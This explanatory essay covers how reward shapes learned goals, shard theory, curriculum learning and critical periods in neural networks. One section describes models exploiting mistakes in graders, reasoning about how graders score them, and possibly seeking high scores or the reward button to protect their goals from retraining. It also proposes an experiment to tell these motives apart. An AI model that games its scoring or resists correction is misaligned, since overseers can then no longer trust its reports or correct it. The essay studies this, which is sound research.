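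Training selects for reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, and people don't generally make that their goal. Training also selects for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

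This is a good reply as long as the robot is rewarded when it does the task and only then. But a careless grader may sometimes reward a robot for hiding rubbish under a carpet. In those cases, a robot that cares about tidiness earns less reward than one that cares about pleasing the grader, so the update favours the second. The robot might learn to care about grades in general, or only to hide rubbish under carpets. We can't tell which from the equation, because it doesn't describe how a habit learned in one situation extends to others.

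Another objection is that some learning methods are proven to find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies with a joke about a learner who would find it extremely rewarding to take cocaine on the other side of the world. If the proof applied, the learner would eventually have to travel there. But the guarantee holds only for learners that try everything often enough, which real learners don't do.

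The step from the update to the learner's "thoughts" has a weak point. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, then corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. Giving the robot a second weight, for whether the walls are blue, shows why. Both weights start at 0, so wall colour plays no part in the first decision. If the robot bins the rubbish in a blue room, the update raises both weights to 0.5. The reward has strengthened a connection that had no effect on the decision, and the robot will now be less inclined to bin rubbish in a white room than in a blue one.

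Turner also discusses whether anyone should speculate in English about changes to a network's weights. He isn't certain his account is right, but he thinks it is better than the usual one and says he is "provisionally reasoning ahead anyways". This is a fair defence of using words where no theory exists, but it doesn't make the conclusions about an advanced AI's motives as secure as the equation, which supports only the claim that reward need not be a goal.

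*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's view, that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. Critics have also pointed to programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching for moves with a high predicted value and so does aim at its estimate of future success. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world.

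In a footnote to the essay, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That choice is almost exactly the test for a reward optimizer. He adds that pleasure may differ from the brain's reward signal, so the example is not decisive. It still weakens the case for using people as evidence that learners care mostly about things in the world.

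### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope extended this account to human values in 2022 and called it shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations because of past rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a "friendship" shard, which influences their decisions when friends are around.

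In Pope and Turner's example, a baby drinks some juice and first learns to grab a juice pouch it can see, then to look for the pouch, and then to work out where the pouch might be. The baby ends up valuing juice, which is part of its picture of the world, although the original reward came from a sweet taste.

Pope and Turner assume that most brain circuits start out more or less random, and that the brain learns by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement. Developers also train networks from random weights by prediction and reinforcement, so similar values might form in a similar way. In an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about risks from AI, the host Daniel Filan describes shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

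Pope and Turner think people are the best available evidence on how a learner acquires values. We know of no other intelligent learners with values as complicated as ours, and billions of people have acquired them. Evolution is a less direct comparison, because it selects among whole animals over generations, while training changes one network step by step. This difference doesn't undermine Turner's reply about selection, which uses evolution only to show that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it.

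But all these people have the same kind of brain, and nobody knows its learning rule in detail. If human values depend on something that networks lack, studying more people won't reveal it.

### What shard theory has to explain

Evidence from behaviour genetics seems to contradict the idea that people learn their values from scratch. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with their relatives, to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. In a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, the average heritability was 49%. Researchers have found heritable differences in food preferences, religious commitment and moral attitudes, and estimates for political values are around 40%. Growing up in the same family often explains much less of the difference between people.

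A defender of shard theory can reply that heritability concerns why people differ, not how a value develops in any one of them. Suppose genes make sweet things more rewarding for one child than for another. Both children learn their love of juice from experience, but genes would explain much of the difference between them. Genes can also change what a person finds rewarding later in life, as happens at puberty. And a brain can inherit a detailed layout but still learn from random starting connections, just as image networks have a designed layout but start with random connection strengths.

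This reply is easier to accept for juice than for politics, because nobody has identified inherited rewards that would produce political differences. It also makes people a less useful guide to AI. If our values depend heavily on the rewards evolution gave us, a network with different rewards may acquire very different values even if it learns in the same way.

Another objection, from neuroscience, concerns conscious control. Conditioning is only one of the brain's ways of learning. A person can ignore a tempting snack because of a diet, or adopt a goal after reading about it, without ever having been rewarded for that goal. People get many of their long-term goals from watching and listening to others. A person may also reach for a snack out of habit without being aware of wanting it.

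Shard theory allows for planning. A "be healthy" shard might steer someone away from the sweet shop before the sight of sweets can activate a "sweets" shard. The neuroscientific critics answer that if this always worked, nobody would struggle with a diet. Shard theory can also explain a failed diet by supposing that the sweets shard was stronger that day. But then it can explain both buying sweets and walking past, so by Yudkowsky's standard it gets no credit for explaining either unless someone measures the strength of the shards beforehand.

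Rescorla and Wagner's model is a useful comparison for shard theory. Both involve strengths that can't be observed directly, but their model specifies how much these change on each trial and how they combine, so it implies that B gains 0.016 in strength. Shard theory has no equation for how fast a shard grows or what happens when two shards conflict. Its supporters can reasonably say that a young theory has to begin somewhere and that Kamin's account was also purely verbal, but Kamin had an experiment that the older view had trouble explaining.

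The closest thing to such an experiment on a network came in 2023. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to guide a mouse through pictures of mazes, rewarding them when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. Turner and several colleagues studied a network trained only on mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze.

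Turner and colleagues found parts of the network whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. By changing this activity, they could often draw the mouse towards a spot with no cheese. Another change made the mouse behave as if the cheese were not there. These results fit the idea of separate influences that depend on the situation, which had led them to look for such influences inside the network. But the results are only weak evidence for shard theory in particular. An imperfect learned rule for finding cheese could equally explain them, and shard theory didn't predict in which mazes the mouse would choose the corner.

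The mouse went to an empty corner, which earned no reward, so it was not reliably pursuing reward. But the network's only input was pictures of mazes, so it had no information that it was in training.

### Learners that know about the grader

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, exams and the training of AI systems. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case, but his argument applies to it rather directly, because he expected reward to become a goal mainly when the learner already has thoughts about reward. A pretrained model can produce such thoughts from the start, and if they help it score well, training can make them more likely.

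Work in 2025 and 2026 has shown that this concern is realistic. Models trained by reinforcement sometimes exploit mistakes in the tests that score them instead of doing the task, and some models reason in writing about how a grader will judge their answer. These findings make it harder to hold Turner's view that reward-seeking is unlikely in trained systems, though he never said it was impossible.

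The findings don't settle what goals such a model has, if it has any. It may have learned a set of tricks that worked in training, like the robot that hides rubbish under carpets. It may seek high scores wherever it can get them. Or it may seek a high score as a means to another goal, since a system that understands its training could expect a low score to change its goals. In a comment that Turner quotes, Pope similarly suggested that an AI might seek control of the reward button to protect the values it already has.

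Turner's definition suggests how an experimenter could begin to tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter could give a model a task in a setting unlike its training, and make it clear that a false report will earn full marks while honest work will earn none. A model with only a few learned tricks may have none that fits, so it may do the work honestly. A model that aims for high scores should file the false report. A model that seeks high scores only to protect its goals should file the false report when it believes the result will feed back into its training, and stop doing so when it believes training is over.

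## Teaching the easy things first

Teachers usually start with easy examples, and so do people who train animals with rewards. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) traces experiments on this practice back to a 1927 study of dogs. According to the paper, animals often fail to learn a task at all unless they start with easy examples, and one standard decision task for mice has six stages of increasing difficulty. Researchers have tried the same approach with neural networks since the early 1990s. They call it curriculum learning, and the claim is that a network learns faster or better if it sees easy examples before hard ones.

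We can see why this might be true from a network with two weights, r and d:

output = r × signal + d × distraction

The right answer always equals the signal, so training should bring r to 1 and d to 0. In an easy example the signal is 1 and the distraction is 0. In a hard example both are 1. The weights start at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.25 each step moves a weight by half the miss times that weight's input:

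easy example first: r = 0.5, d = 0, then r = 0.75, d = 0.25

hard example first: r = 0.5, d = 0.5, then r = 0.75, d = 0.5

The order doesn't affect r, but the network that started with the hard example gives the distraction twice as much weight. The hard example doesn't show which input matters, so a network that starts with it gives weight to both. Starting with the easy example partly blocks the distraction, much as the light blocked the tone in Kamin's experiments.

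However, engineers often train a network on the same examples many times. If we keep repeating these two in the same order, d shrinks by a quarter with each further pass in both networks. After 20 passes it is about 0.001 in one and 0.002 in the other, so the order hardly matters by then. Another reason to start human beginners on easy examples is that they can get discouraged, which doesn't happen to a network.

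### Two attempts to teach a toy grammar

In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on an invented language with 10 nouns and 12 verbs. A typical sentence was "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network read one word at a time and had to predict the next. Its 70 middle units also received their own previous state as an input, which gave the network a memory. It needed this memory because the choice between "see" and "sees" depends on "boys", four words earlier.

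When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes got the main verb right but made mistakes inside the clause, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". Elman then divided the training into five stages of 10,000 sentences each. The first stage had no sentences with "who" clauses, and their share rose by 25 percentage points at each stage until every sentence had one. The network went through each stage's sentences five times. It learned the grammar and also did well on new sentences.

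Elman knew that children don't hear language in stages like these. In a second version, the network received the full language throughout, but Elman erased its memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this span stage by stage, much as a child's memory grows. The first stage now took 12 passes instead of five, but the network eventually did just as well.

His explanation was that short sentences teach basic distinctions, such as singular and plural, while keeping related words close together. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and keeps no copy of past examples, so what the network learns early limits what it can learn later. If it learns the right distinctions first, it is already close to a good solution when it starts on the hard sentences.

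By the same reasoning, starting small can do harm. Elman's example is a task with two inputs, where the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose we first train a network without the case where both inputs are 1. The remaining three cases also fit the rule "answer 1 if either input is 1", and the network typically learns that rule. When we then add the fourth case, the network can't change its weights enough to learn it.

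Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat Elman's result with the same network layout and nearly the same grammar. They also added rules about meaning, such as that only humans could walk something, and it had to be a dog. They compared two training programmes, each with 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. In one, three-quarters of the sentences had "who" clauses from the start. In the other, the share rose from zero to a quarter, a half and then three-quarters.

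Rohde and Plaut ran each programme 20 times on six versions of the grammar, for a total of 240 runs. Starting small never did better, and overall it did worse. It did especially badly on the version without rules about meaning, which was the closest to Elman's. On that version, networks that started with the full language cut their error from 2.6 to 0.024. They also looked for a case where starting small helped, and found one in an artificial language where every sentence had a clause unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

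The two teams had chosen different settings. Elman's weights started between −0.001 and 0.001, and Rohde and Plaut's between −1 and 1. Elman's network therefore started with almost no access to earlier words. In these networks a unit's output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its total input, so a word that arrives through a weight of 0.001 changes a middle unit by at most 0.00025. One word later, after passing through a second such weight, its effect on another unit is below one ten-millionth. With weights of 1 it could be 0.06. Elman also used a learning rate of 0.1, compared with Rohde and Plaut's 0.004, and a different measure of error.

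These differences probably explain why Elman's network failed on the full language, but not why it succeeded when trained in stages. When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings like Elman's, both training programmes did much worse, and starting with the full language still worked better.

Rohde and Plaut agreed with Elman that early learning affects later learning, but they thought the effect was bad. They argued that such networks learn short-range patterns first without any help, and that starting with simple sentences only leads them to build inefficient representations, which they must then rebuild. We can't tell from the advice "start with simple sentences" whether what a network learns early will be useful later, and the advice doesn't cover starting weights.

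The dispute mattered to linguists because of a proof by E. M. Gold, which many took to mean that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. Gold had shown that a learner who gets only correct sentences, chosen almost arbitrarily, cannot learn most interesting kinds of language. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) argues that the proof doesn't apply under more ordinary assumptions. Real speakers use some sentences more often than others, and a learner that predicts the next word can use those frequencies as evidence.

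### Easy first, hard first or random

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues brought the idea to a wider audience with their paper *Curriculum Learning*. They reported benefits from putting easy examples first. In one of their tests, as in the example with r and d, a small network had to learn which inputs to ignore. Over the next decade some researchers confirmed the benefit, while others found that starting with the hardest examples worked as well or better.

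Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image networks to test whether starting with easy pictures helps. They rated a picture as easier the more consistently networks classified it correctly when it was not among their training pictures. Other measures, such as how early in training a network learned the picture, gave similar rankings. They tried 180 schedules for adding harder pictures. One began with the easiest 20% and brought in the rest after 80% of the training time.

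They ran every schedule with the easiest pictures first, with the hardest first, and in random order. In the random order, the training set still grew, but difficulty didn't determine when pictures were added. With a normal training time of about 100 passes through the data, the three orders did equally well on two standard collections of small photographs, and none was significantly better than ordinary training.

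Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training as many attempts as the schedules, compared the best results, and found no advantage for the schedules. Comparing the schedules with the average ordinary run would have suggested a benefit, since many of them beat it. But the best of 180 equally good schedules will typically land about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by luck.

They also found a likely reason. Networks of similar design learn pictures in much the same order, even when nobody arranges the pictures. Training with the hardest pictures first changed this order, but training with the easiest first hardly did, because the networks were already learning in roughly that order.

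Easy-first training did help in two situations, one of which was very short training. Easy-first order made no difference at 17,600 steps, but it helped at 1,760 and helped more at 352, about one pass through the pictures. At 352 steps, random order with a growing training set also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set rather than from the order of difficulty.

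The other situation was training with wrong labels. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in one collection of pictures, and easy-first training did best by a wide margin at every level. Pictures with wrong labels count as hard, because networks rarely predict a random label. At 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures. Leaving out mislabelled pictures is useful, but it isn't the same as showing the easy ones first.

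The pattern held on larger collections of food photographs. Wu and colleagues warn against extending it to very different tasks, since they tested only image classification.

### When order can matter at all

Saglietti and colleagues solved a simple case exactly. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network that ignores half of its inputs. An example is easy if the ignored inputs stay constant and hard if they vary a lot. With a very large number of inputs, random fluctuations in training average out, so equations can predict the student's accuracy throughout training, and these predictions closely matched simulations.

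If the student sees each example once, putting the easy ones first speeds up learning but makes little difference to the final accuracy. The order brings no benefit when the teacher uses every input, because the student then has nothing to ignore. Saglietti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sorted cartoon demons by a feature such as horn length. Easy-first training helped a great deal when three-quarters of the features were irrelevant, and not at all when none were.

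The equations also show how studies could reach opposite conclusions. If the student's weights start out large, putting the hard examples first works best. In some conditions, easy-first and hard-first orders both beat a random one, perhaps because the student can make better use of clean examples once it has finished with the noisy ones. The result about large weights may not explain Elman's dispute with Rohde and Plaut, even though their weights started a thousand times larger than his. The student is a much simpler network with no memory, and Rohde and Plaut got the same ranking with tiny weights.

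The benefit disappears if the student trains on the easy examples until it stops improving and then does the same with the hard ones. For each set of examples, the student's loss is shaped like a single bowl, so the second stage ends at the bottom of the bowl for the hard examples, wherever it began. The loss of a network with more layers doesn't have this shape, so the order of the examples could in principle have a lasting effect, but Saglietti and colleagues saw no clear sign of one in other researchers' experiments.

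They suggest making the student remember, by adding a penalty to the second stage:

loss = ordinary loss + k × (distance from the first-stage weights)²

If a single weight ends the first stage at 3 and the ordinary loss in the second stage is (w − 5)², training without the penalty ends at 5. With the penalty and k equal to 1, it ends at 4, so the first stage still affects the result. With the best choice of k, staged training improved the student's final accuracy, especially when few inputs mattered. It also helped a one-layer network that had to name one photograph while ignoring another beside it. The old advice to teach the easy things first was therefore incomplete for this kind of learner, because training must also keep the weights close to where the first stage left them.

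### Language models and the learning rate

Developers usually pretrain large language models on a single pass through an enormous body of text. That is closer to the situation in which the order of examples helped, but putting easier examples first has mostly given disappointing results in pretraining.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to train good language models on about as many words as a child might encounter. Its two main tracks have limits of 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that curriculum learning was the most popular approach in the first round. Thirteen teams tried it, about 42% of the total, and most got no consistent improvement, though one such model performed well.

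*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared training on texts in random order with ordering them by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order. A curriculum mainly changed which texts they saw in each phase, though it may also have kept the last part of training more stable. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues ran a larger project, *Beyond Random Sampling*, training over 200 models with six measures of difficulty. They also tried interleaved orders, which go from easy to hard several times.

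Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found that lowering the learning rate during training had obscured much of the benefit. Developers normally lower it because smaller steps reduce the effect of random noise in the examples. In these experiments it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so for a slope of the same size, the last text moved the weights only a three-hundredth as far as a text at the peak rate. The model therefore barely learns from the best texts if a developer saves them for the end.

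Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sorting the texts from low to high quality gave a clearly lower loss than random order when the learning rate was constant. When the rate stayed level and then fell almost to zero, the advantage nearly vanished, and the models averaged 50.3% on eight benchmarks with sorted texts and 50.6% with random order.

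They then kept the learning rate constant and reduced the noise differently, by averaging the weights from six points late in training. Training on sorted texts now gave a score of 51.0%, compared with 49.9% for random order. The best recipe combined averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate, to about a third of its peak, and beat random order with the usual schedule by 1.64 percentage points.

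This is good evidence that earlier studies tested the idea under unfavourable conditions. But Luo and colleagues sorted texts by quality, and a well-written text is not necessarily easy. Their order is closer to "save the best for last" than to the teacher's advice, although researchers now call both a "curriculum".

Developers already follow a version of this newer rule. Many of them finish pretraining with a stage of carefully chosen text, such as mathematics. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that tested when to introduce that text. Starting the mathematics early and mixing it with ordinary web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, but keeping it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. Nothing else had changed, so the better order depends on the learning rate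 schedule. In all 19 series of runs that varied when the rate fell, the best choice was to introduce the mathematics while the rate was still high and lower the rate only during the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a small language model. Extra curated text in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along.

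*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to choose where in training to place high-quality text. The method tests a finished model on its own training texts in the order it saw them, and the loss is lowest on the texts it has retained best. Inserting high-quality text at the point of lowest loss gave the best results, and with some schedules that point came well before the end of training. Developers can predict the point from the training settings without training a model first.

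In pretraining, ordering the training data now raises average benchmark scores by about one or two percentage points, and only when developers adjust the learning rate to suit the order. Those figures come from models that are small by current standards. For ordinary image training with clean labels, the gain is roughly zero.

Training in a planned order may improve a model's reliability more than its best score. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned language models to write designs for neural networks. Models trained in random order usually matched the best score of those trained in the planned order, but their results varied much more from one pass to the next. After its seventh pass, one model trained in random order produced no working design in 15 attempts.

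Teaching the easy things first helps most in reinforcement learning, which is also closest to animal training. A beginner may never complete a hard task by chance, and a learner like the cleaning robot doesn't update at all when its reward is zero. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), a program trained on a designed sequence of six practice environments succeeded every time. With random sequences, it succeeded 10% of the time under a short training budget and 63% under a longer one. Sorting the random sequences from simple to complex raised the short-budget success rate only from 10% to 13%, so most of the benefit came from choosing environments that prepared the learner for the final task.

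## Stages and sensitive periods in childhood

Children learn many things in a regular order that nobody chose for them, unlike the order of examples in a curriculum designed by engineers. For example, they can tell animals from plants before they can tell robins from canaries. Their understanding also tends to advance in spurts. Developmental psychologists have found that poor sight or hearing can do lasting harm early in life and much less harm later. A network's layout usually stays the same throughout training, so if a network shows similar stages and sensitive periods, they must have a cause other than the brain maturation that might explain them in children.

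### Animals before canaries

Psychologists can study how infants who don't yet talk group objects by watching which toys they touch one after another. In experiments of this kind by Mandler and Bauer, described in *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, 18-month-olds distinguished animals from vehicles, but not dogs from horses or cars from motorcycles. By 30 months, they could make these finer distinctions too. But according to *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*, children over three tend to learn the word "car" before "vehicle" or "Beetle". The broad-to-narrow rule therefore describes how children group objects better than how they name them.

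*The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition* (McClelland and Rogers) describes an older theory in which people store knowledge in a tree. A fact about all animals is stored once, under "animal", and a person who wants to know whether a canary breathes looks under "canary" first and then higher up. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) summarises a theory in which knowledge is instead stored in the weights of a network, and experience changes those weights a little at a time.

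Researchers tested the theory on a small network that received an item, such as a canary, and had to output its properties. During training, the network's internal activity first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Nobody had given the network these categories. Psychologists call this order progressive differentiation, but the simulation alone couldn't explain which features of the examples or the training produced it.

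### The same order from an equation

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) found the explanation by exactly solving a simpler case, a deep linear network with two layers of weights. This is one of the solvable settings on which Simon and colleagues base their case for learning mechanics.

A small example, close to one of theirs, has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. We can write these facts as a table of ones and zeros, and a standard method called singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of patterns. The first pattern is what all four items have in common. The second separates the animals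 from the plants, the third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose.

Each pattern has a strength, s, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The strengths here are about 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1. The animal-plant pattern is stronger than the canary-salmon pattern because it involves all four items and every property except growing, while the other involves only two items and two properties.

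Call the amount the network has learned of a pattern a. In a two-layer linear network, a is the product of two weights, one in each layer. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight and to the amount still missing, s − a. If the two weights start equal and training takes very small steps, this gives:

rate of change of a = (2 ÷ τ) × a × (s − a)

The number τ (tau) is a unit of time set by the learning rate. Apart from this unit, it is the equation that made the network in the earlier example learn a strong feature before a weak one. Its solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value, a₀, and levels off at s:

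a = s × e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

To find when the network has learned half of a pattern, we set a to s/2. Then e^(2st/τ) must equal s/a₀ − 1, so:

half-learning time = (τ ÷ 2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

For three patterns that all start at 0.01, the times are:

s = 4: (τ ÷ 8) × ln 399 = 0.75τ

s = 2: (τ ÷ 4) × ln 199 = 1.32τ

s = 1: (τ ÷ 2) × ln 99 = 2.30τ

The logarithm changes little from one pattern to the next, so the time to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s. Broad distinctions usually produce the strongest patterns, so the network learns them first.

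The factor a causes the spurts by making learning start slowly. With a starting value of 0.01, the effect is mild. With a starting value of one millionth, the weakest pattern stays below 10% until 5.8τ, then rises from 10% to 90% within 2.2τ. Smaller starting weights make the wait longer but don't change how long the spurt lasts.

A linear network with one layer ends with the same answers but learns them differently. If it starts from zero, it has learned half of every pattern at 0.69τ, regardless of the pattern's strength, and it learns fastest at the beginning. It shows no spurts and does not learn broad patterns before narrow ones. The order depends on having a second layer and the spurts depend on small starting weights, neither of which could have been inferred from the words "broad before narrow".

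The informal description also needs correcting, because in the equation the order of learning depends on a pattern's strength rather than its breadth. If birds differ from fish more than animals differ from plants, the middle-level pattern can be the strongest, and the network learns it first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people find words such as "bird" easier than "animal" or "robin". They add that children do naming tests at a later age than touching tests, and that some words are more common.

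Children also sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, for example that worms have bones. The network makes similar mistakes. When it has learned only the first pattern in the table, it treats every item as the average of all four, so its output for "the salmon flies" is 0.25. When it has also learned to separate animals from plants, the output rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The output drops to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, this output stays at 0 throughout training. Training lowers the total error as fast as possible, which can temporarily make a particular answer worse.

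Saxe and colleagues used the same approach on another informal idea, that some categories are more coherent than others. "Dogs" seems a better category than "blue things", because dogs have more in common. But this definition is circular, since we need to know which properties matter to find the members, and which items are members to find the properties. For a simple kind of category hidden in random data, they derived a number:

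coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items × properties in the category) ÷ √(all items × all properties)

If the result is 1 or less, the network never learns the category. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties, which scores 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 properties, which scores 0.71.

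The match with children is only qualitative. The theory predicts the order and shape of development for a learner whose examples have known patterns, but not the month in which a child will tell dogs from horses. It shows that a brain could learn broad distinctions before narrow ones without a built-in timetable, though a brain might also do so for another reason.

### Stages in larger networks

Recent work has made the theory of stages more exact. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how the time training stays near one incomplete solution grows with the logarithm of 1 ÷ the starting size, while the time it takes to move to the next does not. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that noise from randomly chosen examples leaves the sequence of stages largely intact.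 The noise in each feature peaks before the network has finished learning it.

Researchers have found similar results for the networks behind chatbots. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. When the starting weights are small, the weights that determine where the model attends barely change during the first stage, while others quickly take on a simple structure. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models learn broad distinctions, such as verbs versus other words, before finer ones such as tense. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer learned an invented grammar over 150,000 steps. It had found the broadest categories of words by step 24,000 and found the narrower ones later.

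*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds that generators of text and images learn in stages, and compares this to a child who groups sounds into syllables, then forms words, then phrases. That child goes from small pieces to large ones, while the infant sorting toys goes from broad categories to narrow ones. Both children learn in stages, so we can't use that idea alone to predict the order in which a network will learn. For a deep linear network, we can work out the order from the strengths of the patterns.

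### A blurred start

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a kitten could permanently lose sight in an eye that had been covered early in life. Children with cataracts face a similar risk, and surgery is less likely to restore normal sight if it comes late. Biologists call a stage of life when experience has such lasting effects a critical period. They usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make connections in the brain harder to alter with age.

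Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a critical period in a network that classified small photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained the network first on blurred pictures and then on clear ones for 160 more passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as without blur. In another experiment, they blurred the pictures for only 40 passes, starting at different times. The blur did the most harm during the early period of fast learning, and little or none late in training.

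Some changes did no lasting harm. When Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down or shuffled the labels early in training, the network recovered quickly after they undid the change. Upside-down pictures still contain edges and textures, so the early layers can learn useful features from them. Adult humans also adapt to glasses that turn the world upside down.

The most surprising result was that replacing the early pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Someone who knew only that early deprivation is harmful would expect the opposite, since noise removes everything. Achille and colleagues argue that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail. They compare this with animals raised in the dark, whose critical period can last longer than that of animals raised in the light.

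To look for a cause, they measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose quickly early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving, and blur did the most harm when the dependence was high. In a network trained for too long on blurred pictures, the top layer remained the most important even after the pictures became clear. These measurements show when the network settles into a structure, but they don't prove that this is why it fails to recover.

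Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) had instead proposed that newborn babies' blurry vision helps them learn to take in a face as a whole. On this view, babies treated for cataracts have trouble with faces later because their first sight is too sharp. A network simulation seemed to support the idea. But Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, found that the simulation mostly showed that a network tested on both sharp and blurred pictures does better if it has trained on both. When they corrected the method, the advantage of starting with blurred pictures disappeared. Both accounts sound reasonable, but the evidence from networks favours the view that early blur does harm.

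### Two eyes in a linear network

Achille and colleagues found critical periods in several kinds of network, and also when the learning rate stayed constant. But their networks were too complicated to solve mathematically. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced the effect in the kind of network that Saxe and colleagues had solved. The network had two separate paths from input to output, like two eyes, and added the paths' outputs together.

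We can follow a simplified version with one pattern of strength 1. Call the amounts learned by the two paths a and b. Each path has two layers, so with time measured in units of τ:

rate of change of a = 2 × a × (1 − a − b)

rate of change of b = 2 × b × (1 − a − b)

Both amounts grow by the same percentage at any moment, so the ratio between them never changes. If both start at 0.01, both end at 0.5.

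If we block the second path until the first has reached 0.5, b is still 0.01 when we unblock it, so the ratio is 50 to 1. The ratio then stays the same until learning stops, with a at 0.98 and b at 0.02. The second path can still learn as well as before, but it learns little because the first path removes most of the error. If we instead block the second path after both have reached 0.5, neither path changes, because no error remains.

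With only one layer in each path, a and b would share the remaining 0.49 equally, and b would end at about 0.26. Kleinman and colleagues likewise found that the same early block has a larger effect in deeper networks.

They also simulated an experiment by the anatomist R. W. Guillery in a network. When one of an animal's eyes is covered and a small part of the other eye's retina is damaged, the covered eye later learns to see only in the area that the damaged part would have served. In the network, they temporarily blocked one path and permanently stopped the other from learning one pattern. The blocked path later learned only that pattern. This is good evidence that competition can produce the effect, because if old connections simply became stiff, we would not expect one part of the eye to recover.

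In this model the network as a whole still gives the right answers, because the open path makes up for the blocked one. Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran another experiment to see whether early training could harm performance. They trained networks to fill in the gaps in one table of 100 rows and 100 columns, and then in another with a simpler structure. With 2,000 entries visible, long training on the first table made networks with two or three layers worse at filling in the second. The many patterns they had already learned let them fit the few visible entries without finding the simpler solution. The harm disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were visible, or when the first table was no more complicated than the second.

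These networks had no chemistry, no ageing and no units that could get stuck, so a critical period doesn't require any of them. Chemical changes may still help cause the critical period in kittens, together with whatever causes it in the networks.

### Starting a second language late

People who start a second language after childhood usually don't learn it as well as those who start early. They are also much less likely than young children to forget their first language if they stop hearing it. Some researchers think a biological timetable causes these differences, and others think learning itself makes the brain less flexible.

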